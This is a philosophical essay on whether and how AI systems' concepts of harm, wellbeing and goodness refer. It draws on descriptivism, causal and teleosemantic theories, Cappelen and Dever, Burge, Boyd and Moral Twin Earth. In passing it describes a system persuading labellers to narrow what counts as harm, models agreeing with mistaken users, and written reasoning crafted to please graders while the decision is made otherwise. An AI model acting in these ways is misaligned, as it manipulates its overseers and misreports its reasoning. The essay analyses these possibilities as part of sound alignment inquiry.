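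and the system cannot be wrong about anything. The carer's case scored below 0.5, so it isn't a case of harm in the system's sense. If the system disagrees with people about 300 of its 50,000 training cases, it is right about those as well. Retraining could not correct it, and would only replace one concept with another.

Moral functionalists reject the human version of this view. Elliott and Isserow warn against thinking that "obligatory" refers to whatever is obligatory according to folk morality. The term's role involves much more than which acts get the label, so the property that best fills that role may not match every label. An act that is obligatory according to folk morality may in fact be optional, or even wrong.

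The other candidate for the description is the representation's role in everything the system has learned, including which inputs activate the representation and how it affects other representations and the output. Suppose a language model has learned from many accounts of abuse that abusers often isolate their victims, that victims may defend their abusers, and that losing control over your own life is bad for you. If the model still labels the carer's case "no harm", that label conflicts with the rest of the role. The property that best fits the whole role may well cover the carer's case, which would make the label a mistake.

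In the harm-labelling system, the concept has a much thinner role. Jackson and Pettit think children learn moral words from examples, from being shown how to reason with them, and from seeing how people expect someone who applies them to act. The system's 50,000 labels supply only the examples. The property that best fills such a role is probably whatever the system's own labels track, so the two readings give nearly the same answer for this system. Whether a system can be wrong about harm therefore depends on how much it has learned besides the labels.

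The concept of harm may have two roles in a language model, one in what the model says about harm and one in how it sorts cases. Robinson's *Moral Functionalism, Ethical Quasi-Relativism, and the Canberra Plan* describes a similar problem with people, who readily assert some truisms, perhaps picked up from religion or pop psychology, that have little influence on how they apply the relevant words. Robinson suggests looking instead at how people use the words in practice. For a model, that would mean giving more weight to how it sorts cases than to its definition of harm, although relying only on how it sorts cases would lead back to the decision rule.

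We cannot predict what the system will do from either reading. A model can learn that people tend to avoid acts they believe are wrong without having that tendency itself. Some philosophers hold that believing you ought to do something necessarily inclines you to do it. If they are right, a system with no such inclination has no beliefs about what it ought to do, but it could still classify other people's acts perfectly.

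### Conceptual roles in language models

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill applied a related idea to language models in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022). In conceptual-role theories, a representation gets its meaning from its relations to other representations. Piantadosi and Hill argued that language models probably capture important aspects of meaning this way. They added that we cannot determine what a model's internal states mean from its architecture, training data and training objective, and that we have to examine how those states relate to one another.

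Pock, Ye and Moore (2023), in *LLMs grasp morality in concept*, extend this approach to values. They say that the concept of fairness is everything fairness means, such as impartiality, and everything that means fairness. A model forms these links as training adjusts its weights. They conclude that even models without alignment training are "already aligned to human values", though only "in concept". That is a large qualification, since a person can understand honesty very well and still be dishonest.

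These accounts leave it unclear when a model is mistaken. Pock and colleagues imagine a model that sees nothing wrong with helping a friend spread fake news. They suggest we might treat this as a sign of moral meanings that exist in society instead of immediately calling it an error. That could be true of some odd answers, but others will be wrong, and it is hard to tell which are which with an account that sets "real" referents aside.

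The Ramsey–Lewis method looks for the property in the world that best fills the concept's role and compares the model's answer with that property. But a model trained on a whole society's writing also learns that society's contradictions, and as Robinson points out, no set of properties can satisfy an inconsistent theory. Someone has to remove the contradictions first, and two people who removed them differently might get different referents for "harm".

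### Ignorance and error

Kripke used the Gödel and Schmidt case to argue that people can refer to someone even if the only description they have fits somebody else. A similar case is possible for values. Suppose a system learns about wellbeing only from the records of a badly run care home and forms ten beliefs about what it calls "wellbeing", such as that residents who have it sleep a lot, rarely complain and never ask to go out. Real wellbeing fits four of these beliefs, while docility fits eight.

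If every belief counts equally, the system's concept of "wellbeing" refers to docility, so its belief that sedatives increase "wellbeing" is true. A descriptivist can allow for a few errors, because the concept refers to whatever fits the system's beliefs best, even if the fit is imperfect. But with enough errors, something else fits better, and the concept refers to that instead. The beliefs that would have been errors are then true.

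Many people would prefer to say that the system is badly wrong about wellbeing, but this judgement seems less secure than Kripke's about Gödel. If the system has no other contact with people who care about wellbeing, it isn't obvious why its concept should be about wellbeing at all. If it got the word from such people, the judgement is more convincing, but then the word's history, rather than the description, fixes what it refers to, contrary to descriptivism.

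Jackson and Pettit discuss a similar case, in which someone with only a rough idea of what a TKO is (a technical knockout, in boxing) hears that John Doe lost on one. This person can accept the claim by being confident that John Doe lost on whatever people who know about boxing mean by "TKO". Jackson and Pettit deny that the word therefore means the same to this person as it does to people who know about boxing, because there would then be no point in asking what a TKO is. This argument is weak if the issue is reference, because someone who asks what an elm is may already be referring to elms and want to know more about them.

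Their better argument against relying on the intention to mean what others mean is that this intention neither guarantees success nor is required for it. They imagine an isolated mathematical genius who wrongly believes that other mathematicians count 1 as a prime number, and who decides to exclude it. He ends up using "prime number" exactly as other mathematicians do, despite intending not to.

### The permutation problem

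Michael Smith raised a different objection, the permutation problem, in *The Moral Problem* (1994). If you replace all the value words with variables, the remaining structure may not be enough to tell one value from another. Smith introduced the problem with colours. Suppose your only platitude is that orange lies between red and yellow. With variables, this becomes "y lies between x and z", which stays true if you swap red and yellow.

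The same thing can happen with moral words. Take three platitudes:

- Good is the opposite of bad.
- Right acts promote what is good.
- Wrong acts promote what is bad.

Replacing the value words with variables gives three sentences: g is the opposite of b, acts with r promote g, and acts with w promote b. All three are still true if g is badness, b is goodness, r is wrongness and w is rightness, so badness fills the role of "good" just as well as goodness does.

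A functionalist can reply that folk morality has input and output clauses too. Once you add "beatings are usually wrong", the swap fails, because beatings aren't usually right. Smith doubted that moral platitudes provide enough such connections, since people explain many moral terms largely through other moral terms. The reply works fairly well for "harm", because people agree about beatings and poisonings, but less well for telling "unfair" from "unjust", because their clear examples are largely the same.

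The reply also assumes that we already know what "beating" refers to. Lewis's method defines new terms using old ones that people understand. A model trained only on text learned "beating" the same way it learned "harm", from how the word relates to other words. If we replace its whole vocabulary with variables, only a pattern is left, and many different collections of things could fit that pattern. Training on images might help by tying some ordinary words to what they stand for. Reference magnets would also help, if some properties are easier to refer to than others.

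### Rigidified and causal descriptions

Descriptivists can also try to improve the descriptions. If somebody else had taught Alexander, "the teacher of Alexander" would have referred to that person, while "Aristotle" would still have referred to Aristotle. Descriptivists usually fix this by adding "actual" to make the description rigid. "The actual teacher of Alexander" refers to the person who taught Alexander in the real world, even when we are talking about an imagined one.

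Suppose a system's concept of harm is "whatever the labellers condemn". If the labellers had approved of isolating old people, isolating them wouldn't have been harm. If the concept is instead "whatever the labellers actually condemn", isolating them would still have been harm in that case, provided that the real labellers condemn it. A system could make "whatever the labellers condemn" cover less by persuading the labellers to approve of more. Adding a date to the description would prevent this, because the system could not change what they condemned on the day they labelled the cases. Whether a system would try to persuade them depends on its motivating state.

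Rigidifying the description doesn't help with ignorance and error, however. In Kripke's story, "the actual discoverer of the incompleteness of arithmetic" still refers to Schmidt, and the concept learned by the system trained on bad care-home records still refers to docility.

A causal description deals with these cases better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Jackson's argument that Twin Earth is itself conceptual analysis. When people judge that "water" refers to different liquids on the two planets, they reveal that they use the word for whatever causally regulates its use in their community. A descriptivist can include this causal link in the description, which for a value concept might be "the property the labellers were responding to". The system with ten beliefs about wellbeing could then be wrong about most of them and still refer to wellbeing, as long as the people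 who supplied its examples were responding to wellbeing. The permutation problem also becomes less serious, because the labellers responded to different things when they wrote "good" and "bad".

But the labellers may have been responding to several things at once. In all 1,000 scenes, the care-home staff responded to how residents looked, and to their wellbeing only to the extent that it was visible. "The property the staff were responding to" therefore fits apparent comfort at least as well as wellbeing. We could change the description to "the property the staff were trying to detect", which seems closer to what we want, but we would then have to explain what makes the staff's own concept refer to wellbeing.

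It is also unclear which systems have a causal description. The harm-labelling system might not represent its labellers at all. Elliott and Isserow allow that people may know folk morality only tacitly, as they know the grammar of their language, or that folk morality may be an abstraction that best explains how people think and act. If we apply the same standard to machines, we could attribute a causal description to almost any of them. Descriptivism would then give the same results as the causal theory in every case, but only because we had written the causal theory into the description.

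A stricter standard would require the system to represent the labellers as responding to something they can misjudge, and to use that representation when it classifies cases. Developers could test for this by showing a language model the 1,000 care-home labels along with a doctor's report that three of the "well" residents were hiding pain. If the model then changed its answers about other residents who showed the same subtle signs, without seeing new labels for them, that would be some evidence that it treats the labels as fallible evidence of something else. If it changed its answers only about the three residents in the report, that would suggest it was still relying on the labels.

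A causal description can also be empty. Jackson and Pettit observe that an intention to mean the same as other people doesn't settle what they all mean. Developers now often use one model's labels to train another. The second model's concept of harm might be "whatever the labellers were responding to". If the first model was only predicting what other models would say, that description doesn't pick out harm unless somebody further back was responding to actual cases of it.

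## What would it refer to if causes and history fix reference?

Descriptivists can bring in causes only if they suppose that the system somehow represents its labellers as responding to something. Externalists hold that a system's concept refers to wellbeing if the right history connects the two, even if nothing inside the system describes the connection. They disagree about what the right history is. It could be a chain of causes, membership of a community whose usage the system defers to, or a process of selection that gave the concept a function.

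### SmartCredit

In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) imagine a bank that uses a neural network called SmartCredit to assess mortgage applicants. A customer named Lucie gets a score of 550 and a rejection, and asks what makes that number an assessment of her creditworthiness. The bank shows her the network's ten layers of 128 neurons and roughly 150,000 connections, and lets her watch the calculation, but this doesn't answer her question. Cappelen and Dever think the answer lies in how the network came about, just as a speaker's use of "Feynman" refers to Feynman because of where the name came from.

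Kripke's theory doesn't fit SmartCredit without changes, because the network never pointed at a risky borrower and named the property, and it never intended to use "high risk" the way its programmers do. Cappelen and Dever respond with what they call anthropocentric abstraction. They remove the details of the human pattern that only humans have and look for the same structure in the machine. Training then takes the place of the baptism. Programmers label past customers "high risk" or "low risk", and a scoring function rewards the network for matching the labels, which anchors its output to the property of being high risk.

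Labelling mistakes can make it unclear which property a network is anchored to. Suppose a programmer labels thousands of old loans by whether the borrower defaulted, but mistakenly marks three reliable borrowers, A, B and C, as high risk. The network might then be anchored to the property of being high risk, or to the property of being either high risk or one of A, B and C. Cappelen and Dever describe two rules that could settle this. One anchors the network to whatever property the cases with the same label actually share, and the other anchors it to the property the labeller intended to mark.

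These rules give different results for the care home, where staff ticked "well" for 20 residents who were hiding pain. The residents ticked "well" all looked comfortable, but not all of them were well, so the first rule anchors the system to a comfortable appearance. The second anchors it to wellbeing, because that is what the staff meant to record, so the 20 ticks are mistakes that the system has inherited.

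The second rule looks better, but it depends on what labellers intend. Companies often give paid labellers a written guideline, and a conscientious labeller may intend only to mark what it covers. If the guideline for "harm" omits isolation, the intended property omits it too. You could appeal instead to the intentions of whoever wrote the guideline, but a company's lawyers and safety researchers may have wanted different things from it.

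Even the scoring function could affect reference. If a borrower is high risk and the network lowers its estimate of that from 1% to 0.1%, the Brier score, which squares the error, rises by less than 2%. The log-loss score, which uses the logarithm of the probability, rises by half. Training on log-loss therefore discourages extreme errors more strongly. Cappelen and Dever imagine that bitcoin speculators are unusually hard to assess, and that the simplest property fitting the labels well is "high risk" by one score but "bitcoin speculator or high-risk non-speculator" by the other. An engineer's routine choice of score would then have changed what the system's output means.

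Cappelen and Dever adapt a principle from Timothy Williamson to choose between such theories. The principle favors the interpretation that credits the speaker with the most knowledge. In one example, Alex, who believes that faces reveal character, looks at Bea and concludes that "she" has three character traits. Bea has none of them, but a stranger in New Zealand has all three. Alex is still talking about Bea, which Williamson explains by the fact that Alex can see her in front of him, so this interpretation credits him with more knowledge. For AI, Cappelen and Dever propose that we instead pick the theory that gives the most knowledge to us, the people interpreting the output.

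They accept the odd consequence that the meaning of SmartCredit's output can depend on how many bitcoin speculators live nearby and whether the bank lends to them. Two banks could therefore run the same network and get outputs with different meanings. This way of assigning meaning may be reasonable for a tool meant to inform people, but it is much less useful for predicting a system that acts by itself, because the network is the same at both banks.

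### Which link in the chain?

In the care home, a resident's wellbeing causes a smile, the smile causes a staff member to tick a box, and the tick adjusts the network's weights. All three are in the causal history of the network's concept, so we need a reason to say that it refers to wellbeing and not to smiles or ticks.

Ostertag, in *Language Models and Externalism*, raises the same difficulty for "water". He argues that an explanation has to cite a difference. For example, John had untreated syphilis and José and Maryan didn't, so untreated syphilis explains why he got paresis, a disease that only people with untreated syphilis get, and they did not. Similarly, history can explain why our word "water" refers to H2O and not to XYZ, the liquid on Putnam's Twin Earth, since XYZ played no part in that history. But history alone can't explain why the word refers to H2O and not to oxygen, because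 every encounter with water was also an encounter with oxygen.

Ostertag argues that deferring to chemists doesn't solve this problem, because even chemists don't always reserve "water" for pure samples of H2O. A chemist who asks for more warm water for a bath will accept a normal mix of isotopes, but may not accept it in an experiment that is sensitive to isotopes. Ordinary speakers would have to defer to exactly the right subset of chemists' uses, and causal history alone doesn't explain how they do that.

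For a value concept, one way to select a link in the causal chain is by the labeller's intention. Staff who tick "well" mean to record how the resident is, not how the resident looks. An externalist can say that the staff's word "well" got its reference from earlier speakers, so this appeal to intention isn't circular. But it does require somebody in the chain to have intentions, which a purely causal theory was supposed to avoid.

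Another reply appeals to several causal chains. Suppose the developers also collect labels from medical examinations and residents' diaries. The smile is part of the chain that runs through the staff, but not of the other two. Wellbeing is a cause in all three, so it is a better candidate for what the concept refers to. This is a good reason to collect varied evidence, but it doesn't fully settle the question. A resident who hides pain from staff may also hide it from a diary, and "looks well to staff, passes the examination or writes a cheerful diary" fits the labels at least as well as wellbeing does. You can exclude that disjunction only by claiming that some properties are more eligible to be referred to than others.

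Gareth Evans's version of the causal theory doesn't help much here. He held that a name refers to the dominant causal source of the information speakers associate with it. This works when the candidates are separate things, such as two mathematicians, but wellbeing and a smile are stages of one process, and both are sources of the same information.

### Copying and retraining

A network's history can also continue after its initial training, and Cappelen and Dever ask when later changes preserve reference. In their simplest case, programmers in Oslo train a network on photographs of ducks and email it to Austin. The copy's outputs seem to be about ducks too, though the Austin computer has never processed a duck photograph.

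In their next, harder case, programmers have a network that recognises Pacific black ducks and want one for eider ducks. They use another program to adjust the network's weights according to a description of an eider's colouring, without collecting any eider photographs. The resulting network usually labels eiders correctly. Whether its outputs are about eiders depends on whether adjusting the weights this way counts as passing reference on. Kripke had no reason to consider such a case, since nobody can edit a person's brain like this.

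The case most relevant to values is a cancer detector that keeps adjusting its categories after training, until it disagrees with many of its original labels. Cappelen and Dever describe three things that might have happened:

- The detector has become better than its trainers at finding cancer, and is correcting their mistakes.
- "Cancer" was a confused category, and the detector now tracks a medically better one.
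- The detector has gone wrong and tracks a meaningless mixture of features of the blood.

An externalist has to say in each case whether the outputs are still about cancer, and Cappelen and Dever admit that no simple application of Kripke's model will settle this. They find it plausible that many such questions have no answer yet and that the answers will depend on decisions people make as they get used to these systems. They add that similar questions would arise about a human researcher who kept using the word "cancer" through similar changes.

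This may be right about meaning, but a hospital needs to know whether the people the detector flags are ill before speakers settle on a linguistic convention, and it can find out by examining them. A system that had revised its concept of harm would be harder to check, because people disagree about the difficult cases.

### Categories we have no word for

The detector that found a better category than "cancer" might be using a category that no human has. In *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, Cappelen and Dever (2024) imagine a community in which lifespans are falling for no known reason. Researchers give an AI system medical records, weather data, court rulings and traffic records, and it identifies a crucial factor whose examples include some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent high-pressure system. The factor may be real and yet fit none of our categories.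 Cappelen and Dever call this alien content. They also consider alien metasemantics, in which the system's states get their meaning in a different way than our words do.

Cappelen and Dever apply this to value alignment using Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. If a system has no concept of harm, we can't give it that law. They conclude that we have to settle whether AI has alien content before we can think about alignment.

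That seems too strong. People train guard dogs to leave children alone without settling whether dogs have a concept of a child, and developers can reward a system for behaving harmlessly without knowing what concept it forms. A shared concept matters more when the system has to apply an instruction to a case that its training didn't cover and nobody foresaw. Even then, sharing the concept isn't enough, since a system could understand Asimov's law and ignore it.

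Cappelen and Dever think the law could still be useful if the system's content were alien. We could look for a concept in the system that corresponds closely enough to harm, which they call bridging, for example by checking whether facts about human flourishing determine what the concept applies to. Or we could learn the system's concept ourselves, which they call integration, possibly by deferring to the machine.

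### Deference

Normally it is the learner who defers to people who know more. Tyler Burge's arthritis case, from *Individualism and the Mental* (1979), shows how much can depend on this deference. A patient has had arthritis for years and has many true beliefs about it, but she wrongly thinks it has spread to her thigh. When her doctor tells her that arthritis affects only joints, she accepts this and asks what is wrong with her thigh.

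Burge then imagines the same patient, with the same bodily history and inner experiences, in a community where "arthritis" also covers ailments like the one in her thigh. When she says the same words to the doctor there, they are true. Burge concludes that the patient isn't thinking about arthritis in the second community, because nobody there has that concept. So she is thinking about different things in the two cases, even though nothing inside her differs.

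Burge's case is easier to extend to values than Twin Earth, because it depends only on how other people use a word, not on what a liquid is made of. A system could have the concept of harm and still be wrong about whether isolation is harmful, just as Burge's patient had the concept of arthritis but wrongly believed he had it in his thigh. The system would, however, have to belong to a community whose members use "harm" correctly.

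A system may not belong to such a community. Cappelen and Dever point out that externalism is true of our language partly because we accept correction from experts and care where a name came from. If we didn't, the arguments for externalism would fail and our words would refer in some other way. So we can't assume externalism holds for a machine just because it holds for us.

Unlike Burge's patient, the harm-labelling system doesn't accept correction, because its weights are fixed and it has no way to ask what a label meant. A language model comes closer, because it can accept a correction and revise related answers. But language models also tend to agree with users who are mistaken, whereas the patient defers to people who know about arthritis and would not have changed her mind just because a stranger contradicted her.

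People can also defer in two ways, which give different concepts. Cappelen and Dever illustrate them with an invented word, "gloobish", which people use for the feature that makes a certain machine's red light flash. If the word means "whatever feature the machine picks out", deference is part of its meaning. But the word could instead mean P, the property the machine actually picks out, because people defer to the machine. In that case, deference fixes the meaning without being part of it.

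In the care home, "what staff would tick" has deference built into its meaning, so if the staff began ticking "well" for docile residents, those residents would fall under the concept. A system that defers in the second way has a concept of wellbeing that it got from the staff, and the staff's new ticks would be errors. Developers want this second kind of deference. Cappelen and Dever warn that it is harder to get, because deferring may involve thinking that the other party knows more, and it isn't clear what would count as thinking that in a machine. It is also unclear who the experts on harm are, since no profession has the authority over "harm" that doctors have over "arthritis".

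### Do language models' words refer?

Philosophers have argued about these conditions most closely in connection with language models. Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, start with ants whose trail in the sand happens to look like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" but means nothing. In their next example, a student called Luke texts you the same sentence, which he got from the only thing he has ever read about Peano. Luke has said something false about Peano, because Gödel proved the theorem.

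Luke knows nothing true about Peano that would distinguish him from Gödel. When Luke uses the name "Peano", it still refers to Peano because he got it from a community whose use of it goes back to Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that the same may be true of a language model trained on the sentence Luke read. The strings in its training data have histories that connect them to things in the world, whether or not the model has access to them. This is a reply to critics who object that the model only receives strings of symbols.

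Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have proved that models' words refer. They leave open whether a model belongs to a speech community, and whether it needs some minimal intention to use words as that community does. They warn against demanding more of a model than of a child, who can refer to things without being able to explain what a speech community is.

In *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, Koch argues that no intention is necessary, while assuming that language models have no mental states. Kripke required an intention to exclude people who give an existing name a new use, like the person who calls an aardvark "Napoleon". Koch requires only that something ensure continuity between earlier and later uses. In people, an intention does this when they first pick up a word, and afterwards it is enough that they don't decide to use it differently. In a language model, training does this, because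 developers build the model to use words as they are used in its training texts.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue against this in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, starting with ambiguity. Whether a speaker who says "A bat is stuck in the window" means an animal or sports equipment depends on what the speaker intends. They argue that words in general need intentions to fix which conventions apply, and that language models don't have them, since developers train the models only to predict tokens, the fragments of text that the models process. On their view, we read meaning into a model's output as we might read it into the ants' trail. They call this ersatz meaning, and they accept that people can learn true things from it.

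Part of their evidence is weak. They say that a model encodes "bat" as the same vector, or list of numbers, whichever meaning is relevant. That is true of the vector a model starts with, but later layers adjust it to the context. Mandelkern and Linzen cite work finding that in BERT, an early language model, the vectors for different senses of a word form separate clusters. So something inside the model could determine which kind of bat a sentence is about, though this doesn't show that the model intends anything.

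Hattiangadi and Schoubye's better objection to purely causal theories is that most effects don't represent their causes. A footprint is the effect of a foot, but it doesn't represent the foot. They also imagine a community whose language has the same grammar as English but a completely different interpretation. If the statistics of the texts were the same, a model trained on either language's texts would learn the same weights and produce the same output, so it responds to the statistics and not the meaning. An externalist can accept this. Putnam's two Oscars were the same inside, but their word "water" referred to different liquids, so identical weights don't show that two models' words refer to the same things, or that they refer to nothing.

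Ostertag is more cautious. He accepts that a model's output could in principle refer if the model had the right intentions, or if reference didn't require deference. But he doubts that models have such intentions, and he thinks history alone isn't enough for reference.

For ordinary names, Koch's position seems the most convincing of these. If a model writes that Peano was Italian, it seems strained to deny that the sentence is about Peano, and training ensures a good deal of continuity with how people use the name. Koch extends the argument to words such as "water", "money" and "woman", which apply to anything of the same type as certain samples. Moral words may or may not work like that. But a word's reference can be passed on however the word first got it, so if "good" refers to something when people use it, a model could inherit that reference.

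Koch argues that a model inherits the reference of its words during pre-training, when it learns to predict human text. This continuity is least secure for value words, because developers deliberately change how models use them in later training. If a company trains a chatbot to call any request about a competitor's products "harmful", the chatbot may have a false belief about harm, or "harmful" may have become a new word, as "Napoleon" did when the owner gave that name to an aardvark. Koch acknowledges that developers could train a system to depart from human usage, but does not treat this as the normal case.

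In *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, Rhee (2026) accepts the externalists' point about history but finds it incomplete because it doesn't explain how inherited reference guides a model's behavior. A model has to treat "Paris" differently in a question about France and in one about Texas. Rhee says it does this with a referential profile, a structured set of ways of distinguishing, describing, correcting and drawing inferences about something. Human writing contains traces of such profiles, and training turns them into numerical patterns spread across the model.

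Researchers can look for a profile inside a model, which is an advantage over a history. But using profiles brings back some of descriptivism's problems, since the profile for "wellbeing" in the records of a bad care home would fit docility better than wellbeing. Rhee relies on history to connect the profile to the world, so each account depends on the other.

### Reference through function

According to another family of theories, called teleosemantics, a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating or responding to, and that function comes from a history of selection. A frog snaps its tongue at small dark moving things, which in its natural habitat are mostly flies. If a scientist flicks a lead pellet past it, the frog snaps at that too. If the frog's state were about whatever causes it, it would be partly about pellets. On the teleosemantic view, the frog has made a mistake,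 because its ancestors survived by catching food.

Training is also a form of selection, because it keeps changes to a network's weights that improve its score. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue that a language model's internal states can refer to things in the world if they meet two conditions, which Rhee sets out. The states must carry information about those things through some causal route, and a history of selection must have given them the function of carrying it. The second condition answers the complaint about footprints, because nothing selected footprints to inform anyone about feet.

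But functions are often indeterminate. The frog's state could have the function of detecting flies, food or small dark moving things. These occurred together, so selection would have favoured the same frogs in each case. Ruth Millikan says that the state is about food, because the frog's response succeeds only if the object is food. Karen Neander says that it is about small dark moving things, because that is what the mechanism is built to respond to.

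The developers want the network's state to be about wellbeing, but neither proposal gives that result in the care home. Training keeps a change when the network's output matches the tick, so by Millikan's standard the state seems to be about ticks. By Neander's standard, the state is about what the network responds to in the scene, which is how the resident looks. It would be about wellbeing only if something in the training depended on wellbeing itself, as the frog's survival depended on food.

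### Is the concept about the tick?

The best reply distinguishes what selection rewards from what a part of the system represents. Evolution rewards leaving offspring, but a frog's visual system doesn't represent offspring. A part's function is what it contributes to the result, so a heart's function is to pump blood. Similarly, training may reward matching ticks while some state inside the network has the function of tracking wellbeing, because the network predicts ticks by tracking wellbeing.

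Whether training produces such a state depends on what the network gets to see. Let W be a resident's wellbeing, S how the resident looks and T the tick. If the staff go only by looks, then

P(T | S, W) = P(T | S).

Once you know how a resident looks, knowing how the resident actually is doesn't help you predict the staff's tick. A network that is given the same scene as the staff can therefore match their ticks without representing wellbeing, and training doesn't favor representing it. Suppose instead that the network is given only the previous night's records, which show that a resident slept for two hours and refused dinner. It then has to predict how the resident will look, and an estimate of how the resident is doing would help. Training could select a state in this second network because it tracks wellbeing, even though the reward is the same.

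This reply also applies to language models, which learn from text by patients, doctors and relatives as well as from ticks. An estimate of how a person is doing would help a model predict what all of these people write. If a model forms an internal state that carries this estimate in pre-training, and developers later train the model on the 1,000 labelled scenes, the state may keep its earlier function. The later training could instead build a new state that tracks ticks and leave the old one unused.

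Another reply appeals to the designers' intentions. A kitchen scale measures weight because people made it to do that. If the factory calibrates it with a faulty 1 kg weight, its readings are wrong, even though they agree with the faulty weight. Likewise, if developers built the care-home system to detect wellbeing, the ticks are only a calibration method, and the 20 hidden-pain cases are errors.

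This gives the answer most people want, and it is the right standard for a complaint to the manufacturer. But the scale's purpose comes from outside it, and calling its readings errors doesn't make them more accurate. Likewise, the network's answers can count as errors even if the network has no mechanism for avoiding them.

### From the word to the motivating state

Even if Koch is right that a language model's word "good" inherits its reference from people, this doesn't yet tell us about the motivating state, which steers what the model does. Mandelkern and Linzen limit their claim to the model's words and set aside whether the model itself refers to anything, and Koch does much the same. People pass a word on by using it, and a model picks it up from their texts. Nobody passes on a motivating state that way. Developers shape it mostly by rewarding some actions over others, so its history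 consists mostly of those rewards.

Inherited reference could still reach the motivating state if the word were part of that state. Many models now write out their reasoning before they act. If a model writes "the good option is to call a doctor" and this sentence causes it to call one, then the state that steers it contains the word "good" and whatever reference the word has. This is the strongest case for extending the inheritance, but it depends on the written reasoning driving the action. A model could also decide in some other way and write a justification that graders tend to like. The word would then refer to goodness but have no part in steering the model.

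Even where the inheritance does extend, it doesn't correct mistaken beliefs about the thing referred to. Luke's word refers to Peano, but if you asked Luke to put flowers on the grave of the man who discovered incompleteness, he might go to Peano's by mistake. A model that pursues what is good, with an equally poor idea of what that is, will pursue the wrong things. Because of the inheritance, these would be mistakes by the standard of what the model itself was aiming at. That could matter if the model also tries to find and correct its mistakes.

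A functional account of the motivating state is less encouraging. If training selected the state for producing actions that graders approve of, its function may well be to get approval. The reply about hearts applies here too. A state that aims at people's wellbeing could be what gets the approval, but so could one that aims directly at approval, and the reward is the same when graders are satisfied with both.

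A system's history can affect its behavior only through the physical state it leaves behind. Suppose a file identical to the duck network in Austin had appeared on the computer through a freak copying error, with no ducks or programmers in its past. On a strictly historical theory, its outputs would not be about ducks or anything else, but it would still sort every photograph exactly as the original does. Likewise, two care-home systems with identical weights would treat every resident the same, even if only one had a history connecting it to wellbeing.

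## Do moral words get their reference as "water" does?

If a language model inherits the reference of "good" from people, then what it refers to by the word depends on what we do. Causal theories work well for "water" and "Peano" because people could point to a liquid and name a baby. It is harder to say what anyone could have pointed to when "good" entered the language. *Against and For Ethical Naturalism* (2022) describes the simplest way to extend the theory to ethics, which is to treat "right" like a name that people first gave to some property and speakers have passed on since. A more developed version doesn't require a first naming.

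### What regulates "good"

*How to Be a Moral Realist* (Boyd, 1988) proposes that a term refers to a property if causal mechanisms tend, over time, to make what people say with the term approximately true of that property. These mechanisms include rough procedures for recognising easy cases, true beliefs that people pass on, and deference to experts. When they are in place, Boyd says the property "regulates" the use of the term.

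Boyd's theory requires more than that the property cause people to use the word. Smiles and wellbeing both cause the care-home staff to tick "well". But if the staff withdraw some ticks after a doctor's examination and start asking residents about pain, what they say about who is "well" becomes truer of wellbeing and less true of looking cheerful. On Boyd's theory, that is a reason to think their word refers to wellbeing. If they never corrected themselves this way, the case for wellbeing would be much weaker.

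Boyd suggests that a cluster of human goods regulates our use of the word "good". The cluster probably includes friendship, cooperation, control over one's own life, art and physical recreation. These goods tend to occur together because, in moderation, they support one another, and because social arrangements such as education, democracy and habits of mutual respect help sustain them. Boyd calls such a cluster homeostatic, and says that actions are good to the extent that they promote these goods or the arrangements that sustain them together.

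"Healthy" works in a similar way. The properties of a healthy body support one another, medical research can reveal that some of them matter more than people thought, and no amount of research would resolve some borderline cases. If "good" is like this, we should expect it to have borderline cases too. The account also gives a plausible answer about the carer who cut the elderly man off from his friends and took over his decisions. The man lost two of the goods on Boyd's list, and his cheerfulness doesn't cancel that.

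One objection is that people have used moral language in ways that had little to do with human needs. In the sixteenth century, many people accepted the divine right of kings, and the interests of kings and aristocrats explain this better than anyone else's wellbeing does. Boyd accepts this explanation but denies that "right" therefore referred to what suited kings. The doctrine was useful to kings only because talk of rights was connected to ordinary people's needs in other contexts. If "right" had meant "what suits the king", telling people that the king had a right to rule would have done little to persuade them to accept his rule.

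### Moral Twin Earth

In the early 1990s, Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons devised a thought experiment against this theory. Dowell (2014), in *The Metaethical Insignificance of Moral Twin Earth*, quotes their description of a planet much like ours. Its inhabitants use "good", "bad", "right" and "wrong" to evaluate actions, people and institutions, as we do. They use these words to reason about people's wellbeing, usually act on their conclusions, and treat those conclusions as especially important.

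The difference is in what regulates the words. Suppose that on Earth it is the total happiness that actions produce, while on Moral Twin Earth it is something closer to respect for each person. An Earthling says it is right to push one man in front of a runaway trolley to save five others. A Twin says it isn't. The argument then goes as follows:

1. If the causal theory is correct, "right" refers to whatever property regulates its use in the speaker's community.
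2. Different properties regulate "right" in the two communities.
3. The two words therefore refer to different properties, so the Earthling and the Twin can both be speaking truly, and they don't disagree.
4. But they do seem to disagree, about what is right and not about what a word means.

In Putnam's original story, most people accept the equivalent of step 3 for "water". Horgan and Timmons conclude from the contrast that moral words don't get their reference the way "water" does.

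The judgement in step 4 depends on how similar the two practices are. Elliott and Isserow imagine visitors who call an action "right" only if it involves significant cardiovascular activity, and who say that "obligatory" actions promote fat loss and muscle gain. Most people would conclude that these visitors were talking about exercise, not that they had strange moral views.

Väyrynen (2018), in *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth*, replies that the objection never applied to Boyd's own theory, because that theory includes an epistemic constraint on reference, which requires people's beliefs to become truer of the property their word refers to. This is a fair complaint about step 1, which omits the requirement, but a critic can add it to the story. If centuries of debate have made Earthlings' beliefs truer of total happiness and the Twins' beliefs truer of respect for persons, each community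 seems to meet the requirement for a different property, and they still appear to disagree just as strongly as before.

### Does the disagreement need a shared meaning?

Dowell argues that step 4 is no evidence about what moral words mean. In Putnam's story, you use your own word "water" and refuse to apply it to XYZ. In Moral Twin Earth, you have to judge whether your word means the same as a word in an imaginary language that you don't speak. Competence in English doesn't include this skill. Children learn about 60,000 words by the end of high school, many of them from a single encounter. A blind child who recognises water only by its taste and feel, and only in bathtubs and sippy cups, can talk about it competently without knowing what would make a word in another language mean the same thing.

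Dowell also draws on Ruth Millikan's functional theory of reference, which gives no authority to speakers' judgements about such cases. On this theory, an ordinary descriptive word refers to whatever it must correspond to for speakers and hearers to keep benefiting from its use, and they may not know what that is. If moral words work the same way, the story's stipulation that the communities track different properties already implies that they don't disagree, even if they seem to.

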